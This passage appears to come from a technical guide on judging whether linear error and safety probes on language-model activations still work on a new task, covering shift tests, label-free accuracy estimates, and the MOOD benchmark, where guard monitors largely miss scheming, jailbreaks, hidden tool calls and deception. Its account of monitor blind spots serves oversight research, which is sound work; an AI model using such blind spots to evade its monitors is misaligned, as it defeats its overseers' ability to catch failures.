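The domain classifier used to estimate an error bound can also test for shift. The assessor mixes equal numbers of source and target activations, divides them into five parts, trains a logistic regression on four parts to tell the tasks apart, and scores the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every example a score from a classifier that was not trained on it. The AUROC of these scores measures how well the activations distinguish the two tasks.

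Scoring unseen examples is essential because, with 2,560 entries per activation and 400 examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups perfectly on its training data, even two random halves of the source. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) split its data into five parts for this reason when it tested whether the dataset a skin-lesion image came from could be predicted from the image's representation. It ran this test separately from eight distance-based scores, because activations can contain information about the domain that those scores don't detect.

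With 200 examples from each task, the AUROC exceeds roughly 0.55 by chance in 5% of cases. With 50 from each, that threshold rises to about 0.60. The test detects only differences that a linear boundary can find, so it can miss a change in spread that leaves the average unchanged.

The examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target are worth reading. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found that domain classifiers tended to help describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful.

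### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar examples are within each task and between the tasks. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which uses it on hidden states to detect hallucinations, gives the squared form:

MMD² = average k(source, source) + average k(target, target) − 2 × average k(source, target)

The kernel k measures the similarity of two activations x and y. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) sets 1/γ to the median distance between all pairs of examples.

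Suppose activations are single numbers, with source examples at 0 and 1 and target examples at 2 and 3. The median distance is 1.5, so γ is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. The similarity within each task is 0.51 and the average similarity between tasks is 0.16, so MMD² is 0.51 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.70.

In practice, the test needs a few hundred examples from each task. Unlike a linear domain classifier, MMD with this kernel also responds to changes in spread and shape. But the distances depend mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, so MMD can miss a small shift along a low-variance direction even if the probe relies on that direction.

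### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance gives each target example its own score, the distance from the source average in units of the source's own variation:

distance = √((z − μ)·Σ⁻¹(z − μ))

Here μ is the average source activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the source activations. Suppose the source activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. A target example 10 units from the average has a distance of 1 along the first direction and 10 along the second. Ying and colleagues point out that Mahalanobis cosine similarity uses the opposite weighting, so directions with little variation count least. A shift that barely affects the probe's scores can therefore produce a large distance.

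The inverse Σ⁻¹ exists only if there are more source examples than entries in each activation vector, so Gemma-3-4B would need more than 2,560 examples. The usual solution is to keep only the leading principal components. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, activations with 8,192 entries had an effective dimensionality below 100, so 100 components and about a thousand source examples may be enough. The distance then does not include any shift along the discarded directions.

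To set the null level, the assessor computes distances for source examples not used to estimate μ and Σ, and finds the value that 1% of them exceed. If the activations had not shifted, about five of 500 target examples would exceed this value, and ten or more would do so only about 3% of the time.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends treating such distances as a sign of how familiar an input is, not of how confident the model is in its answer. It also describes a relative version that subtracts the input's distance to a general corpus, so that text that is unusual in general doesn't count as specific to the task.

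### The distribution of probe scores

A linear probe's output changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, so the most relevant comparison is between the probe's scores on the source and target tasks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures the difference between them as the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of source and target scores below the threshold. If the two sets of scores came from the same distribution, the statistic would exceed about 0.14 only 5% of the time with 200 examples from each task. With 50 examples from each, that cutoff rises to about 0.27.

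Rabanser and colleagues found that the best way to detect shifts was to pass the data through a pretrained classifier and run a statistical test on the result. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran a KS test on a sliding window of scores from four safety classifiers. The test caught 86.8% of the shifts without raising an alarm on matching unshifted data, and with a window of 100 it took about 40 steps on average to detect a shift. Leong cautions that most of the shifts were between harmful and harmless prompts, so the test detected a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

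Scores also change when the probe is working properly but the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a probe catches 75% of errors and flags 17% of correct outputs. It flags 23% of all outputs when 10% are wrong, and 40% when 40% are wrong. The KS statistic between the two sets of scores would be at least 0.17, which is above the null level for 200 examples.

### A large harmless shift and an invisible harmful one

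Suppose activations have two entries. The probe's score is the first entry, and the probe raises an alarm when the score is above 0. In the source task, errors centre on (1, 0) and correct outputs on (−1, 0). The two classes are equally common, and each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The table gives the AUROC of the best linear domain classifier, then the effects on the probe.

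| Target task | Errors centre on | Correct outputs centre on | Domain classifier | KS statistic | Probe's AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.92 | 16% |
| Movement at right angles to the probe | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.92 | 16% |
| Errors and correct outputs swap places | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 | 84% |
| Movement along the probe's direction | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 98% |

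If the activations shift at right angles to the probe's direction, the tasks become completely distinguishable, but every score stays the same. If errors and correct outputs swap places, the ranking reverses, but the overall distribution of activations stays exactly the same, so no measurement of unlabelled activations could detect the change, however large the sample. If the activations shift along the probe's direction, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold no longer works.

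Both extremes occur in practice. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, calls a shift harmful only if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise could explain, which is 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 examples. On one income dataset, the inputs shifted substantially but accuracy improved.

At the opposite extreme, the relation between activations and correctness changes. Stacey and colleagues found signs of this in error probes. To illustrate it, they reduced hidden states to two directions chosen to predict correctness. Correct and incorrect answers partly separated when the directions came from the same dataset, but largely overlapped when the directions came from a different task.

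A distance measure can also miss a shift because the representation has dropped the relevant difference. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if the image has features that distinguish cats from dogs.

### Distance and unfamiliar failures in MOOD

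The MOOD benchmark, released in May 2026, tests whether distance helps a monitor catch kinds of failure missing from its training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The training set of 85,164 conversations excluded seven kinds of failure, which became the test sets.

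Feng and colleagues then measured each conversation's Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, using the guard model's last-layer activations at the last token. They added a multiple of this distance to the guard model's score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not use the new failures to set it. They set thresholds to give false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations flagged with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

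| Test set | Guard model | Guard model plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

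Average detection rose from 38.8% to 44.8% overall, which includes the familiar unsafe conversations, and from 31.3% to 38.1% on the seven new failures alone. The overall average also rose with each of the other five base models, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. The results depended heavily on the choice of activations, with five other combinations of model and token pooling averaging only 39.3% to 40.6%.

The last two rows show why distance is a poor measure of harm. The combined monitor flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation and almost none of the insecure code, all of which the guard model had missed. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the data used to compute the distance cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left average detection at 44.8%. This fix was easy but required knowing that the examples were harmless.

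Even the Swahili result only partly shows that the shift was harmless. Feng and colleagues translated only safe conversations, so the guard model's 0% false alarm rate does not show that it would catch unsafe ones in Swahili.

### Whether distance predicts the loss

MOOD shows that distance can help a monitor, but an assessor wants to know whether a larger distance means a larger drop in AUROC. No published study appears to have tested this for error probes across tasks, and results from related problems conflict.

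The distance between activations closely tracks the drop in performance when the same inputs pass through a model that has changed by varying amounts. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) injected noise at 51 strengths into 26 sentence-embedding models. Three measures of geometric change had rank correlations of about 0.93 with the drop in accuracy on a sentiment task. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 48 fine-tuning runs of an image-and-text model and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between a measure of representational similarity and how much of its earlier ability the model kept. A new task has no matching inputs to compare, and its activations may relate to errors differently.

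Distance is much less reliable for comparing different kinds of shift. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) fitted regressions to predict image models' accuracy from MMD and another distance between distributions. But *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) found that a model's accuracy could differ greatly between corrupted image sets at nearly the same distance. Between two of these sets, MMD rose only from 87.63 to 88.35, while accuracy fell from 66.5% to 47.7%.

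*Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for AI-written text, measured how far text from five language models lay from the ChatGPT text on which the detectors were trained. Greater distance was associated with smaller AUROC losses, the opposite of the expected relation, with rank correlations between −0.30 and −0.44. Text from the two Qwen models was among the closest to ChatGPT's, yet it caused the largest losses. This is weak evidence of a true negative relation, because only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, most of the losses were small, and the distances came from one separate embedding model instead of each detector's own activations.

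Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between language models by using unlabelled sentences to map one model's activations onto another's. More flexible maps matched the sentences' activations better than a simple rotation did, but probes transferred worse through them. The share of a probe's weight that lay in the directions covered by the sentences was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how much performance the probe kept. So a good match between unlabelled activations did not ensure a good match in the direction the probe needed.

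### Forecasts from the training data alone

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast failure in image classifiers without any target data. They treated the activations for each class of image as a cloud of points and measured the clouds' effective dimension and effective utility. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions a cloud occupies that matter for classification. Effective utility falls when a network compresses the clouds more than separating them requires.

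Chou and colleagues first trained networks on ten classes of image, varying the architecture and training settings. Networks with similar accuracy on those classes performed very differently on new ones, and those with lower dimension and utility tended to do worse. They then compared older and newer versions of publicly available networks on nine other datasets. Using the two measures to choose between versions identified the better one in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with higher accuracy on its original task was right only 37% of the time.

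These results don't carry over directly to error probes. Chou and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on labelled examples from each new dataset, so they were predicting how well a native probe would do, not whether an existing probe's direction would still work. When they kept the classifier fixed, as with a transferred probe, and tested it on corrupted images of the original classes, the measures failed to predict its accuracy. The best predictor was accuracy on the original task. Chou and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to language models.

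The nearest test on language models concerns updates to the model instead of new tasks. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two models, then fine-tuned the models or stored their weights at lower precision, and measured how much AUROC the unchanged probes lost. A predictor given only basic facts, such as the kind of update, the layer and what the probe detects, ranked the losses with a correlation of 0.669. Adding the probe's original performance and related features raised this to 0.681, and adding geometry, such as the distance between class averages before the update, raised it to 0.703. Geometry therefore helped, but most of the predictive power came from the basic facts. Duan describes the predictor as useful for "triage, not certification".

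### Reading the measurements together

The measurements are most useful alongside a rough estimate of the model's error rate on the new task, perhaps from published results on similar questions. For example, the monitor that catches 75% of errors flags 23% of outputs when 10% are wrong. If about 40% are wrong on the new task and it still flags 23%, it catches at most 57% of errors, even with no false alarms. Its detection rate has therefore fallen, although the share of outputs it flags hasn't changed.

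Measuring how far each example is from the probe's training data helps show where the probe is extrapolating. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, found that flagging images far from the training data reduced the error in estimates of a classifier's accuracy by a median of 27% across 13 tasks. A team might likewise set distant examples aside and check them separately.

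In the table, "shift" means a result above the null level from random source splits.

| What the measurements show | Reading | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No shift on any measurement; same kind of work, prompt format and definition of an error | Some reassurance | The usual causes of failure are absent, though the relation to errors could still have changed |
| No shift on any measurement; different kind of work | Neither | Unlabelled activations can't reveal a changed relation to errors |
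| Domain classifier or MMD shows a shift; few distant examples; scores unchanged | Neither | The movement may be at right angles to the probe |
| Many distant examples, whether or not scores have changed | Concern | The source data say little about errors in that region |
| Scores have changed about as much as a known change in error rate would predict | Neither | A working probe would also behave this way |
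| Scores have changed with no expected change in error rate | Concern, first about the threshold | The activations have probably moved along the probe's direction |
| Scores unchanged despite a much higher or lower expected error rate | Strong concern | The detection rate, the false alarm rate or both must have changed |

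## Estimating accuracy on the new task without labels

Measurements of shift do not show how many mistakes a probe will make. Several methods use the same unlabelled batch, together with labelled source examples, to predict the probe's accuracy on the target. Accuracy here means the share of outputs that the probe correctly classifies as right or wrong at its chosen threshold, not the accuracy of the language model.

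The simplest method estimates accuracy as the probe's average confidence over the target batch. A probe that gives an output a 0.2 probability of error classifies it as correct with confidence 0.8. If these confidences were accurate, their average would equal the probe's accuracy, but they are usually too high after a shift. A variant called difference of confidences starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence. If source accuracy is 0.90 and average confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.82, the predicted accuracy is 0.79.

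### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed counting low-confidence examples instead of averaging. For a probe, the steps are:

1. Measure the probe's accuracy on held-out source examples.
2. Find the confidence level below which the share of source examples equals the probe's source error.
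3. Predict that the probe's target error is the share of target examples below the same level.

Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 0.90 on 1,000 source examples. The confidence cutoff is then set so that 100 of those examples fall below it, perhaps at 0.63. Only the number has to match the probe's errors, so these need not be the 100 examples it got wrong. If 28% of target examples fall below 0.63, the predicted accuracy is 0.72. When the alarm threshold is not 0.5, the team can use the distance between the probe's score and that threshold as the confidence.

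Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target data | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts in ImageNet photographs | 0.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Amazon reviews by other people | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 7.1 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
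| Living things of kinds absent from training | 11.4 | 25.7 | 27.0 |

The method beat the alternatives in every row, but its error was large when the target contained unfamiliar kinds of example. Moving a probe from trivia to law is probably closer to that case than to new photographs of familiar objects. Calibration helped many of the image classifiers but would not help a probe in the same way. With two classes, temperature scaling, the standard correction, rescales all the confidences without changing their order, so the same examples fall below the level.

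To explain why the method can work, Garg and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with one informative feature and one shortcut. In their model, mistakes and low confidence occur only when the shortcut conflicts with the informative feature. If such conflicts become twice as common on the target, the shares of mistakes and low-confidence predictions both double, and the estimate is exact. The method can overestimate accuracy if the informative feature covers a narrower range on the target, because the classifier may then make mistakes on conflicts it previously got right.

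### Agreement-on-the-line

Another method compares how often classifiers agree with one another on the two tasks. It rests on a pattern that Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found in hundreds of neural networks. They converted accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, and plotted target accuracy against source accuracy. On many datasets the networks fell on a straight line, and agreement between pairs of networks fell on nearly the same line:

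Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a team can train many probes on the source task, measure how often each pair gives the same classification on each task, and fit the line's slope a and intercept b. It then applies the line to the probe's source accuracy. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is −0.3. A source accuracy of 0.90 has a probit value of 1.28, so the target probit value is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.73. The predicted accuracy is Φ(0.73), or about 0.77.

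A refined version also uses each pair's own agreement on the target. For any pair, the average probit of their target accuracies is

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × (average Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement))

If two probes each have a source accuracy of 0.90 and agree on 92% of source examples and 79% of target examples, this gives 0.81 + 0.8 × (1.28 − 1.41) = 0.71, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 0.76. Three or more probes give enough pairs to solve for each probe's accuracy separately.

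The refined version was off by 1.3 points on satellite images from new places and times, compared with 1.5 for average thresholded confidence. The method also includes a check, because if the agreement points do not lie close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On tissue images from another hospital, the line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement, and the refined version's error rose to 5.5 points. Average thresholded confidence, which has no such check, was off by 11.9 points on those images.

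The method needs probes that make different mistakes. If every pair agrees on 97% of examples on both tasks, the fitted line will predict no loss of accuracy on the new task, even if the probes fail together there. Networks trained from scratch vary enough on their own, but light training on top of one pretrained model may not produce the same variety.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making models differ: giving the final linear layer random starting weights, shuffling the order of the training data, and training on random subsets. Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. For linear classifiers on the features of CLIP, an image-and-text model, predictions on corrupted images were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random starting weights, 37% with shuffled data and 36%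 with subsets. For language models fine-tuned to answer questions and tested on text from Reddit, the errors were 3%, 10% and 14%, in the same order.

This is encouraging for probes because Baek and colleagues had found that the two lines did not match for linear classifiers on raw images. But an ordinary probe would need different training, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has one best solution, and training it to the end gives the same probe from every starting point. Without the penalty, gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in which the source activations vary. The probes keep their random starting weights along other directions, and they disagree if the target activations vary there. This may be why random starts work, though the 2024 experiments do not establish the reason.

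**When the accuracy line holds.** *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem for linear classifiers that shows which shifts preserve the accuracy line. Suppose the two classes centre on μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ. A classifier with weights w has accuracy Φ(w·μ / √(w·Σw)). If the target multiplies μ by α and Σ by γ², every classifier's probit accuracy is multiplied by α/γ, so plotting target against source probit accuracy gives a line with slope α/γ and intercept 0. If the direction of μ or the shape of Σ changes, different classifiers gain or lose different amounts, and their accuracies may no longer fall on one line. A change in the direction that separates errors from correct outputs is a common reason for probes to fail, so an assessor can't assume that the line will hold.

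Kim and colleagues restored broken lines by adapting the networks to unlabelled target data. For images with added noise, this cut the prediction error from 12.0 to 2.3 points. The estimate applies to the adapted network, so a team using this method would have to deploy that version.

Noisy labels are another risk. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), wrong training labels broke the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data for satellite images when networks fitted those labels completely, but not when training stopped early. Early stopping may help probes here too, because they often have more weights than training examples and automatic correctness labels contain many mistakes.

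### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates target error from the source examples that most resemble the target. Each source example gets a weight equal to how much more common its activation z is on the target:

w(z) = p_target(z) / p_source(z)

estimated target error = average of w(z) × (1 if the probe is wrong, 0 if it is right), over source examples

A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target examples can supply the weights. If the classifier gives an example probability d of coming from the target, its weight is d/(1 − d).

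Suppose 800 of 1,000 source questions are short and 200 are long. The probe is wrong on 40 of the short ones (5%) and 60 of the long ones (30%), so its source error is 0.10. If 70% of target questions are long, each long source question gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each short one gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The estimated target error is (40 × 0.375 + 60 × 3.5)/1,000 = 0.225, so the predicted accuracy is 0.775.

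This is correct if the probe is wrong equally often on long questions in both tasks, and likewise on short ones. In general the method assumes covariate shift, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. It also requires every kind of activation in the target to occur in the source. If the source had no long questions, no weight could make up for their absence.

Even when the tasks overlap somewhat, a few source examples can dominate the estimate. A common measure of how many examples effectively contribute is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For n source examples and two normal distributions whose means are δ standard deviations apart, this is about n × e^(−δ²). The table uses the earlier example, in which the tasks' means differ by 0.2 standard deviations along each of several independent directions.

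| Directions | Best domain classifier's error | 1,000 source examples are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 368 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 18 |
| 400 | 0.02 | None |

Language-model activations usually separate tasks at least as well as in the last row, so weights based on the full activations would be useless. Garg and colleagues instead based the weights on the classifier's confidence, a single number whose values overlap far more between distributions. For a probe, this replaces the original assumption with the assumption that outputs with the same score are equally likely to be errors on both tasks. That can fail even under covariate shift, because activations with the same score can have different chances of error, and their proportions may differ on the new task. Garg and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on how they grouped the confidences into bins.

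### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *ODP-Bench*, a much larger test, that the early results had come mostly from easy shifts. They ran ten label-free methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true accuracies, where 1 means the method put the models in the right order.

| Target data | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement-on-the-line |
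|---|---|---|
| Images with artificial corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Online comments from other demographic groups | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Amazon reviews by other people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of the hardest subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The methods did worst on three datasets built around shortcuts. In one, most blond people in the training photographs were women, and the models confidently classified blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues tested subgroups of another dataset without a strong shortcut, the failure disappeared. Error probes also rely on shortcuts, so the poor results are more relevant to them than the good ones. Ranking models is also easier than an assessor's task, since a method can rank 30 models correctly while overestimating the accuracy of each by 20 points.

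Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these three methods on language-model error probes across tasks. The closest work is Duan's predictor of how a probe's AUROC changes when the model is updated. In cross-validation, its predictions were off by 0.024 on average, but it was trained on thousands of labelled results from earlier updates. Duan cites average thresholded confidence and agreement-on-the-line as related work but doesn't test them.

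A team may be able to predict much of a detector's decline on a new task from the language model's accuracy there. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applied a detector that reads hidden states to six unfamiliar question-answering datasets. With the threshold fixed, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 0.95 to 0.88, while the language model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. If the detector had accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers as before, the model's lower accuracy alone would have reduced the 0.95 to about 0.89. Label shift, the change in the proportion of correct answers, could therefore explain nearly all of the fall, although the published figures are averages over several datasets.

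To make this forecast, the team would need the language model's accuracy on the new task. *Operadic consistency* (2026) predicted accuracy to within 3.0 points on average from how consistent each model's answers were. The method needs no labels for the model being assessed, but it needs other models' measured accuracy on the same dataset, which a team with a truly new task would not have.

It is tempting to use the probe itself. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy as the share of examples that an error predictor does not flag. But the earlier monitor with rates of 75% and 17% flags 23% of outputs when 10% are wrong, so this estimate would be 0.77 although the model's accuracy is 0.90. Correcting for the two rates gives the right error share:

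(0.23 − 0.17) / (0.75 − 0.17) = 0.10

However, the correction works only if both rates are the same on the target, and the assessor is trying to find out whether they are.

### Why no method can detect a reversed probe

Garg and colleagues proved that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined without target labels only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the probability of each label for every target input. A method that works under one assumption can therefore be wrong under another, even with unlimited data.

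Suppose a probe gives only two scores, flagged and not flagged. Half of the source outputs are errors, and the probe flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. It flags 35% of outputs in the source and 50% in the target. There are at least two ways to read this:

- **Label shift:** the two rates are unchanged, so 80% of target outputs must be errors. The probe's accuracy is 0.66.
- **Covariate shift:** flagged outputs are as likely to be errors as before, and so are unflagged ones. The probe's accuracy is 0.77.

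The unlabelled data give no reason to prefer either reading. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reviews methods of this kind and finds that each makes an assumption, such as that the share of errors is known or that the classifier is calibrated on the target.

Concept shift can produce much larger mistakes. The next table uses the earlier probe, whose source scores centre on 1 for errors and −1 for correct outputs, with an alarm threshold of 0.

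| Change on the target | True accuracy | Estimate from average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Errors and correct outputs swap places | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Every score rises by 3 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

When the classes swap places, the unlabelled data stay the same, so all three methods predict 0.84. Importance weighting gives every example a weight of 1, and the source-trained probes agree as often as before. Disagreement discrepancy has the same limitation. Such reversals do happen. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies ranked ordinary true and false statements mostly backwards.

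The last row shows a threshold failure. The estimate rises because most scores are now far from the threshold, even though the probe flags almost everything. Unlike the swap, this shift is easy to see in the scores, so a team should compare the score distributions before trusting a high estimate.

Probes trained on different source tasks may warn of failure better than several probes trained on one. Srey and colleagues found that, with some input features, probes from different sources ranked the same target outputs in almost opposite orders. When two probes do this, at most one can be working well. Agreement is weaker evidence that both work, because they may rely on the same shortcut.

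### When errors are rare

When the language model makes few errors, a predicted accuracy has the same weakness as an error bound, because it counts missed errors and false alarms together. In the data from Srey and colleagues, Gemma made 637 claims about books, and only 29 were wrong. At a predicted accuracy of 0.95, the probe would misjudge about 32 claims, so it could miss all 29 wrong ones or none of them.

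The remedy is to estimate mistakes separately for flagged and unflagged outputs. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, do this for image classifiers by choosing a separate confidence level for each predicted class. Here is how it would work for a probe:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 100, of which 40 are false alarms | 150 |
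| Share of flagged outputs below their confidence level | 40%, to match the false alarms | 50%, so 75 estimated false alarms and 75 errors caught |
| Unflagged outputs | 900, of which 18 are missed errors | 850 |
| Share of unflagged outputs below their confidence level | 2%, to match the missed errors | 4%, so 34 estimated missed errors |
| Detection rate | 60 of 78, or 77% | 75 of 109, or 69% |

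The level for unflagged outputs is the least reliable part of the estimate, because here it depends on only 18 source errors. Using separate levels cut thresholded confidence's average error in estimating accuracy from 4.4 to 3.5 points across three image-classification tasks with unequal class sizes and 197 shifts. Other measures were much harder to estimate. Averaged over four methods with class-specific settings, the error was 5.8 points for accuracy, 15.0 for sensitivity (the detection rate for each class) and 27.0 for precision (the share of alarms that are genuine). With an error of 15 points, a team could not tell whether the detection rate in the example had fallen.

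## Rehearsing on held-out task families and proxy tests

The relation between activations and errors may change on a new task, and the team cannot detect this from unlabelled data. It can, however, use labelled data from older tasks to see how often the relation changes between tasks. The team holds out each older task in turn, trains the probe on the others and tests it on the held-out one. The resulting transfer scores come from the team's own model, probe and labels, so they are a better guide than performance losses from other people's experiments. If the behaviour is too rare to supply labelled examples, as sabotage is, the team has to rehearse on staged examples and then judge how closely they resemble real ones.

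### Leave-one-family-out testing

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Group the labelled data into task families before training anything. Datasets drawn from the same exam or website belong together, even if they have different names.
2. Remove duplicates across families, including near-duplicates.
3. Set one family aside. Choose the layer, token and penalty on large weights using only the others, ideally by leaving out each of those in turn and keeping the settings with the best average score.
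4. Train the probe on all the remaining families. Take the scaling of the activations and the alarm threshold from them too.
5. Score the family that was set aside, once. Record the AUROC, the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold, and the number of errors.
6. Run two baselines on the same examples: token probabilities, and a classifier that sees only the words of the text.
7. Put the family back, set aside the next one and repeat.

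Searching for identical text will not find all the duplicates in step 2. Jafar and colleagues found only one exact match among questions from nine medical datasets. When they compared short strings of characters instead, they found 29 pairs of nearly identical exam questions across two of the datasets. A probe trained on one of those two datasets and tested on the other would be tested partly on near-copies of its training questions.

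Step 3 rules out choosing settings by their score on familiar tasks, because settings that look equally good there can differ greatly after a shift, as Stacey and colleagues found with layers. Step 4 is easy to get wrong because most software rescales whatever data it receives. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores its deception probes on new kinds of lie twice, rescaling first with the averages and spreads of the training data and then with those of the new data. An auditor would have the training data's values at deployment. If rescaling with the new data's values works much better, the activations have changed in scale, and a team with an unlabelled batch could correct for that.

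Here is what the results might look like for five families:

| Family left out | Probe | Token probabilities | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The probe had the best average, but its lead over token probabilities came entirely from summaries, and token probabilities did better on arithmetic and code. On code, the probe barely beat a classifier that didn't use the activations, so it may have detected little more than topic or wording.

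The same rehearsal can test the label-free methods. The assessor uses them to estimate the probe's accuracy on each left-out family, then compares each estimate with the accuracy measured from the labels. If average thresholded confidence was off by 15 points on two of the five families, the team knows it could be off by a similar amount on the sixth.

### The Gemma-3 study

Jafar and colleagues carried out a detailed rehearsal of this kind. Their probes use Gemma-3-4B's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether its answer will be wrong. The study used nine medical datasets, which include questions from patient forums, health websites, telemedicine services and licensing exams, and five reading datasets, in which the model has to answer from a passage in the prompt. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded the medical answers against reference answers. Reading answers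 counted as wrong if they shared too few words with the reference.

The table gives the average AUROC on each kind of target. "Entries" are the 2,560 numbers in each activation.

| Training data and method | Medical targets | Reading targets |
|---|---|---|
| The target dataset itself | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| One other dataset of the same kind | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets of the same kind, all entries | 0.627 | 0.763 |
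| The same, with 250 random entries | 0.677 | 0.788 |
| The same, with 250 entries chosen by the best ranking | 0.689 | 0.807 |
| The same, with all entries but early stopping | 0.691 | 0.795 |
| The same, using only the words of the prompt | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| All datasets of the other kind, all entries | 0.489 | 0.500 |

Moving a probe from one dataset to another of the same kind lowered the score by an average of 0.066 on medical questions and 0.050 on reading. Across the 72 medical pairs, the transferred probe's scores ranged from 0.378 to 0.808, and it did worse than the native probe in 49 of them. On reading, it did worse in 15 of 20 pairs.

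Training on all the other datasets removed the average loss. Some of that improvement probably came from having more data rather than more varied data, because the pooled medical probe had about eight times as many training examples as a probe trained on one dataset.

**Why 250 entries helped.** Jafar and colleagues next discarded about nine-tenths of each activation. They ranked the entries by the F-statistic, which is large when the gap between the averages for errors and correct answers is large compared with the spread within each class. On medical questions, the best ranking put first the entries whose F-statistic was high on average and varied little between the source datasets. One possible explanation is that these entries carry a signal of error common to all medical questions.

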